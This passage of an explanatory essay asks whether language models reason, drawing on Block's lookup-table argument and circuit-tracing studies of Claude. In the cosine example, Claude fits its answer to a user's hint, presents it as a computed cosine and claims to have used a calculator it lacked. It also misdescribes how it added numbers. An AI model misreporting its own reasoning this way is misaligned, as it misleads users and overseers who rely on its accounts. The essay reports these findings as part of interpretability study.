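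Lean's checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. If a translator accidentally adds an assumption that can never be true, every conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a proof that shows nothing about the original problem.

The checker also does not show how the model found the proof. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, a model that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. A proof found this way would be as valid as a mathematician's, but the model would have relied heavily on the checker to tell good steps from bad. To judge the model's own reasoning, a reader needs to know how many attempts it made and whether it could recognize the valid proof without the checker.

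A long new proof is still hard to explain as luck, because random strings of symbols almost never form one. The model must at least be good at proposing steps that work. Mathematicians also throw away most of their attempts, and nobody concludes from this that they don't reason, but they usually detect the failures themselves.

### Whether occasional failure disqualifies a reasoner

Jiang and colleagues write that logical reasoning "demands 100% certainty", a standard people don't meet. In psychology experiments with the four patterns, nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, noticeably fewer accept modus tollens, and many accept the two invalid patterns, though the rates vary widely with the wording and subject matter. If a single mistake on these patterns showed that a system doesn't reason, then most people don't reason either.

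The pattern of a system's errors is better evidence of whether it reasons than its error rate alone. A program that always answers "it follows" makes no errors on modus ponens but isn't reasoning. Someone who sometimes misses modus tollens but rejects both affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, whatever the subject, is sensitive to validity. Errors that become more common as arguments get longer suggest an inference procedure that sometimes fails, whereas errors that correlate with an irrelevant feature, as BERT's did with the number of rules, suggest that the system is using that feature instead of logic.

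How a model responds to correction also helps show whether it is reasoning. A person who has affirmed the consequent will usually withdraw the conclusion after hearing that the red light also comes on when the paper runs out. A model should do the same, but it should keep its conclusion when someone objects to a valid step without good reason. If it abandons its conclusion in both cases, it is responding to the disagreement rather than the logic.

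Whether a system reasons is a separate question from whether it is reliable. An engineer checking a bridge design may reasonably refuse to rely on a model that makes one invalid step in a hundred, and may prefer a theorem prover that can't make any. But the engineer would also want a second person to check a colleague's calculations, without doubting that the colleague can reason.

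## Lookup tables and evidence from inside the models

The tests of reversal, premise-dependence and validity mostly compare a system's inputs with its outputs. In principle, a machine could pass all of them without reasoning, by looking up each answer in a list. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that a system can behave sensibly without being intelligent, by which he meant roughly having thought or reason.

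Block imagined programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth. It responds sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and recorded it.

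The machine could also pass structural tests, even though its programmers did all the reasoning. In the earlier example of a bakery on a street where every shop closes on Mondays, they would have stored "yes" for the original problem, "no" for the version with the bakery on another street, and "yes" for the version that mentions the bakery's blue door. If they worked out every answer correctly, the machine's answers would survive reversal, depend on the relevant premises and follow from them.

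Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior itself shows its lack of intelligence, without any appeal to its internal processes. Block had considered some behavioral differences himself. For example, the machine can't discuss this week's news, but neither can an intelligent person who has spent years on a desert island. It also fails any conversation longer than the ones on its list, but human conversations are limited too, by lifespan.

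Under psychologism, an intelligent system can be built differently from a person. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work differently from ours. For example, people might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martians first translate them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. But the lookup machine would be unintelligent whether its list was on paper, on tape or in a brain.

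The structural criteria therefore also need a claim about the procedure inside the system, which is what Marr's algorithmic level describes. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about what the right procedure is.

### The size of the table

A complete lookup table would be far too large for any real language model, even if it only had to handle short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

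50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Even a model with 100 trillion weights would have only 10¹⁴ of them.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, so a more careful programmer would leave them out. Block uses an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A prompt of 100 tokens has room for about four such sentences, which gives 10⁶⁰ combinations, still far too many to store.

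Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. But the size of the table matters when judging a real model. If the model gives good answers to a wide range of new prompts, it can't have a stored answer for each of them, so it must be generalizing. A tester can learn something about the inside of a system from its behavior and the size of its memory. Block would say that anyone who uses this argument has already accepted that the inside matters.

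A system can generalize without inferring anything. A table based on only the last two tokens needs 50,000² entries, or 2.5 billion, which would fit on a laptop. It supplies a next token for all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts by ignoring the first 98 tokens. Another simple program could find the stored question most similar to the new one and repeat its answer. Given the car wash question, it might find a question about walking to a nearby coffee shop and answer "walk".

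Block also suggested a smaller machine of this sort, which would combine a small number of stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father". He thought such a machine might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread things and ramble. The size of the table rules out complete memorization but not a large collection of shortcuts.

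### Tracing a two-step answer

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside a model. This is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to get around this problem. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

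The researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to approximate the work of Claude's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another and the next token. They drew the strongest effects as a graph and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they changed the corresponding activity in Claude and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

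One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. A model could instead have memorized the answer as a single association.

The tests on Claude supported this. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

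In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the prompt about Dallas with the California features from a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. In a lookup table, the entry for the Dallas prompt would contain only "Austin", with no intermediate step to replace.

Intermediate steps also save memory. Suppose a system has to answer the same ten questions about the home state of each of 1,000 US cities. Storing every answer for every city takes 10,000 entries. Storing each city's state, and then ten facts about each of the 50 states, takes only 1,500. Training a network of limited size may therefore favor procedures with intermediate steps, even though the training objective rewards only correct predictions.

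The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. A skeptic could add that the two-step route is just two associations, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin. The swap is evidence against the simplest version of this view, since the second step also worked for a state the prompt never mentioned. But it doesn't show that Claude was applying a logical rule that works for any subject, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Some swaps with places that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the procedure was partly specialized for states.

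### Working backward from a goal

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4, worked out by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had found this number by dividing 4 by 5, so that multiplying by 5 would give the user's answer.

Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Claude's written calculation consistently ended at the new number. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the hint was. Without a hint, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine, but it had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

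Dividing 4 by 5 is a correct way to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5, so Claude's internal computation was much closer to inference than to completing a familiar phrase. But Claude presented the result as the cosine, which made its chain of thought unfaithful.

Claude also worked toward a goal in some rhyming poems. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude began the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word of their choice just before the second line, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined. Even so, a model that writes one token at a time can choose a later word first and then write the earlier words to fit it.

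### Procedures in small transformers

Researchers can sometimes work out nearly the whole procedure a small transformer uses when it has learned a single task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The addition table has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, so a network could store all of it.

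At first, the network did memorize the sums it trained on, and it did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it in effect gave every possible answer *c* a score of

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *k* takes five different values. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, gets the maximum of 1 for every *k*. The wrong answer 12 gets 0.998 when *k* is 1, which is almost as good, but it would get about −0.61 if *k* were 40. Adding the five scores leaves only the correct answer with a high total.

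The network made this change only when training also penalized large weights, which favors compact solutions. The experiment shows that training can replace a memorized table with a general procedure, even when the network could store the whole table, but not how often this happens in a commercial model trained on internet text.

Othello-GPT, another small model, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Researchers trained simple classifiers to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a disc of the other color, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The model's moves therefore depended on its internal record of the position, as a reasoner's conclusions depend on premises.

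Brinkmann and colleagues studied a task closer to deduction in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024). They trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree diagram to a goal. The transformer started at the goal and moved up the tree by one branch per layer until it reached the root. This is backward chaining, a standard method in theorem provers, which start from the conclusion and look for premises that would establish it. When a path had more steps than the transformer had layers, the transformer worked out parts of the path in parallel and joined them.

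In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues looked for general rules inside large language models. Their prompts arranged arbitrary words in patterns, such as "dog, cup, dog", where the third word repeats the first. They identified three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers represented each word by its role in the pattern. Those in the middle layers predicted the next role, and those in the later layers retrieved the word that filled it.

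This result bears on the argument that language models only associate. Gottlieb and colleagues cited evidence that transformers don't handle variables as logical rules require. In Yang and colleagues' account, the roles do work as variables, because the same procedure applies whichever words fill them. However, repeating a pattern is much simpler than most deductions. The result shows that models have one ability that rule-based inference requires, but it doesn't show that they use it whenever they should.

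### Bundles of heuristics

Large models don't always develop procedures as tidy as the one for clock arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude works out 36 + 59 along several parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

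*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes similar methods in other language models and calls them a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6, and raises the scores of tokens such as "5" and "05". A model reaches the correct answer when enough of these rules raise its score.

Some of the rules are general enough to apply to text that doesn't mention addition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering starts from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

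Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix of mechanisms", ranging from memorized text to general procedures. They cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two by removing the parts of a model's weights that matter on only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to solve logical problems and to answer questions about a text in the prompt. This is hard to explain if the model also solves logical problems by reciting text.

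Mechanisms inside a model can also compete. Beckmann and Queloz cite two studies that found a circuit for processing the logical form of syllogisms, and found that mechanisms that respond to the content could overwhelm it. This would explain models' belief bias on such problems. A model that rejects a valid argument with an absurd conclusion may still contain a procedure that would have accepted it.

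### Whether the mechanisms amount to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to argue that models can have three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means representing different descriptions of the same thing in the same way. For instance, an earlier Claude model had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers greatly amplified it, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Understanding the state of the world means connecting such representations into facts and updating them, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means using one procedure that covers many facts, like the one for clock arithmetic.

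The two philosophers treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish it from general reasoning ability, so their indicators are only indirect evidence of reasoning. A model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can recognize the bridge without drawing any conclusion about it. The indicators of principled understanding are more relevant, because carrying out a general procedure on new premises is much of what the structural criteria test for.

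Beckmann and Queloz thought models were weaker at finding a new principle while answering a question. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Newer models score much higher on the original version, so the weakness seems to have shrunk, although the scores don't show what procedure the models use.

They also compare a model to a large committee whose members mostly work in isolation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests more coordination than that. It borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically.

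The study introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how internal activity affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. It shows which concepts the model is ready to put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that the representations of these concepts lie in a band of intermediate layers.

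If the finding holds up, one mechanism could leave an intermediate result where many others can use it, which would make models better at handling unfamiliar combinations of premises than if their mechanisms worked without coordination. The evidence is still new and comes mainly from Anthropic's work on its own model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote a commentary on the study, helped develop the theory that inspired it. They also discussed the study with one of the researchers while Anthropic was revising it, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but not entirely independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which other people can repeat. Whether such a workspace would make a model conscious is a separate question from whether it helps the model reason.

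### How much the circuit studies cover

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they acknowledge that even these explanations capture a small fraction of what the model does. The prompts were short and simple. The Dallas case doesn't show how often Claude takes two steps and how often it relies on a shortcut, or what a newer model does in a proof of several pages.

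The replacement model is another source of doubt. It only approximates Claude's neurons, so the graphs include "error nodes" for activity it doesn't reproduce. It also copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between positions, so the graphs don't show how those patterns arise. The graph for the cosine problem therefore doesn't show why Claude used the hint.

Recognizable features can be misleading too. Beckmann and Queloz mention a study that applied sparse autoencoders, a related tool, to transformers with random weights and still found interpretable features. A label such as "Texas" is therefore weak evidence unless changing the feature changes the model's answers in the expected way.

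The tests on Claude itself partly address this objection, because the original model produced "Sacramento". But a strong enough intervention might make a model use a mechanism it normally doesn't. In another experiment, the researchers had to activate features for synonyms at six times their usual strength before Claude gave a synonym instead of an antonym. The Dallas case is more convincing because suppressing the features the model was already using also had the predicted effects.

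Despite these limits, one well-tested case is enough to refute the view that a language model can only link a prompt to a memorized continuation. But showing that models usually reason would require methods that work on most prompts, including the ones that models get wrong.

### Whether a bundle of heuristics can reason

People also rely on memorized facts and rules of thumb. The school method of addition uses a memorized table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Few people would deny that a child who uses it has worked out the answer, so using a lookup table for part of a problem can't disqualify Claude's method.

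Claude's method guarantees the right answer if the last digit is correct and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because only one number fits both. If the estimate is further off, the method may give a number with the correct last digit that is wrong by a multiple of ten. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead of 95. Errors of this kind would show that the model had used a sound method with an inaccurate estimate, whereas random errors would suggest that it was guessing.

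Other bundles of heuristics have a weaker claim to be called reasoning. The BERT model that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic problems used the number of rules to help predict the answer, although that number doesn't determine whether a conclusion follows. Using the last digits of two numbers to find the last digit of their sum is different, because the first two digits determine the third. A bundle of heuristics seems to count as reasoning about a problem when its parts respond to features that the answer depends on and combine in a way that determines the answer. If the parts respond only to features that often accompany the answer, the bundle is closer to what critics mean by autocomplete.

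Beckmann and Queloz also point out that people can notice when a rule of thumb is failing, override it and look for a simpler principle that explains more cases. In contrast, a shortcut may produce a model's answer even when the model has a better procedure, and a good answer doesn't show which one produced it. This is a strong reason to be careful about trusting a model on unfamiliar problems, but a weaker reason to deny that it reasons when the better procedure does produce the answer, since people often fail to override their own shortcuts.

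When several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, as they did for "Austin", the question of whether the model reasoned may have no simple yes-or-no answer. Researchers can still measure how much the answer depended on the intermediate step. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.90. If suppressing its representation of Texas lowers this to 0.20, most of the probability depended on the two-step route. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the shortcut was nearly enough by itself.
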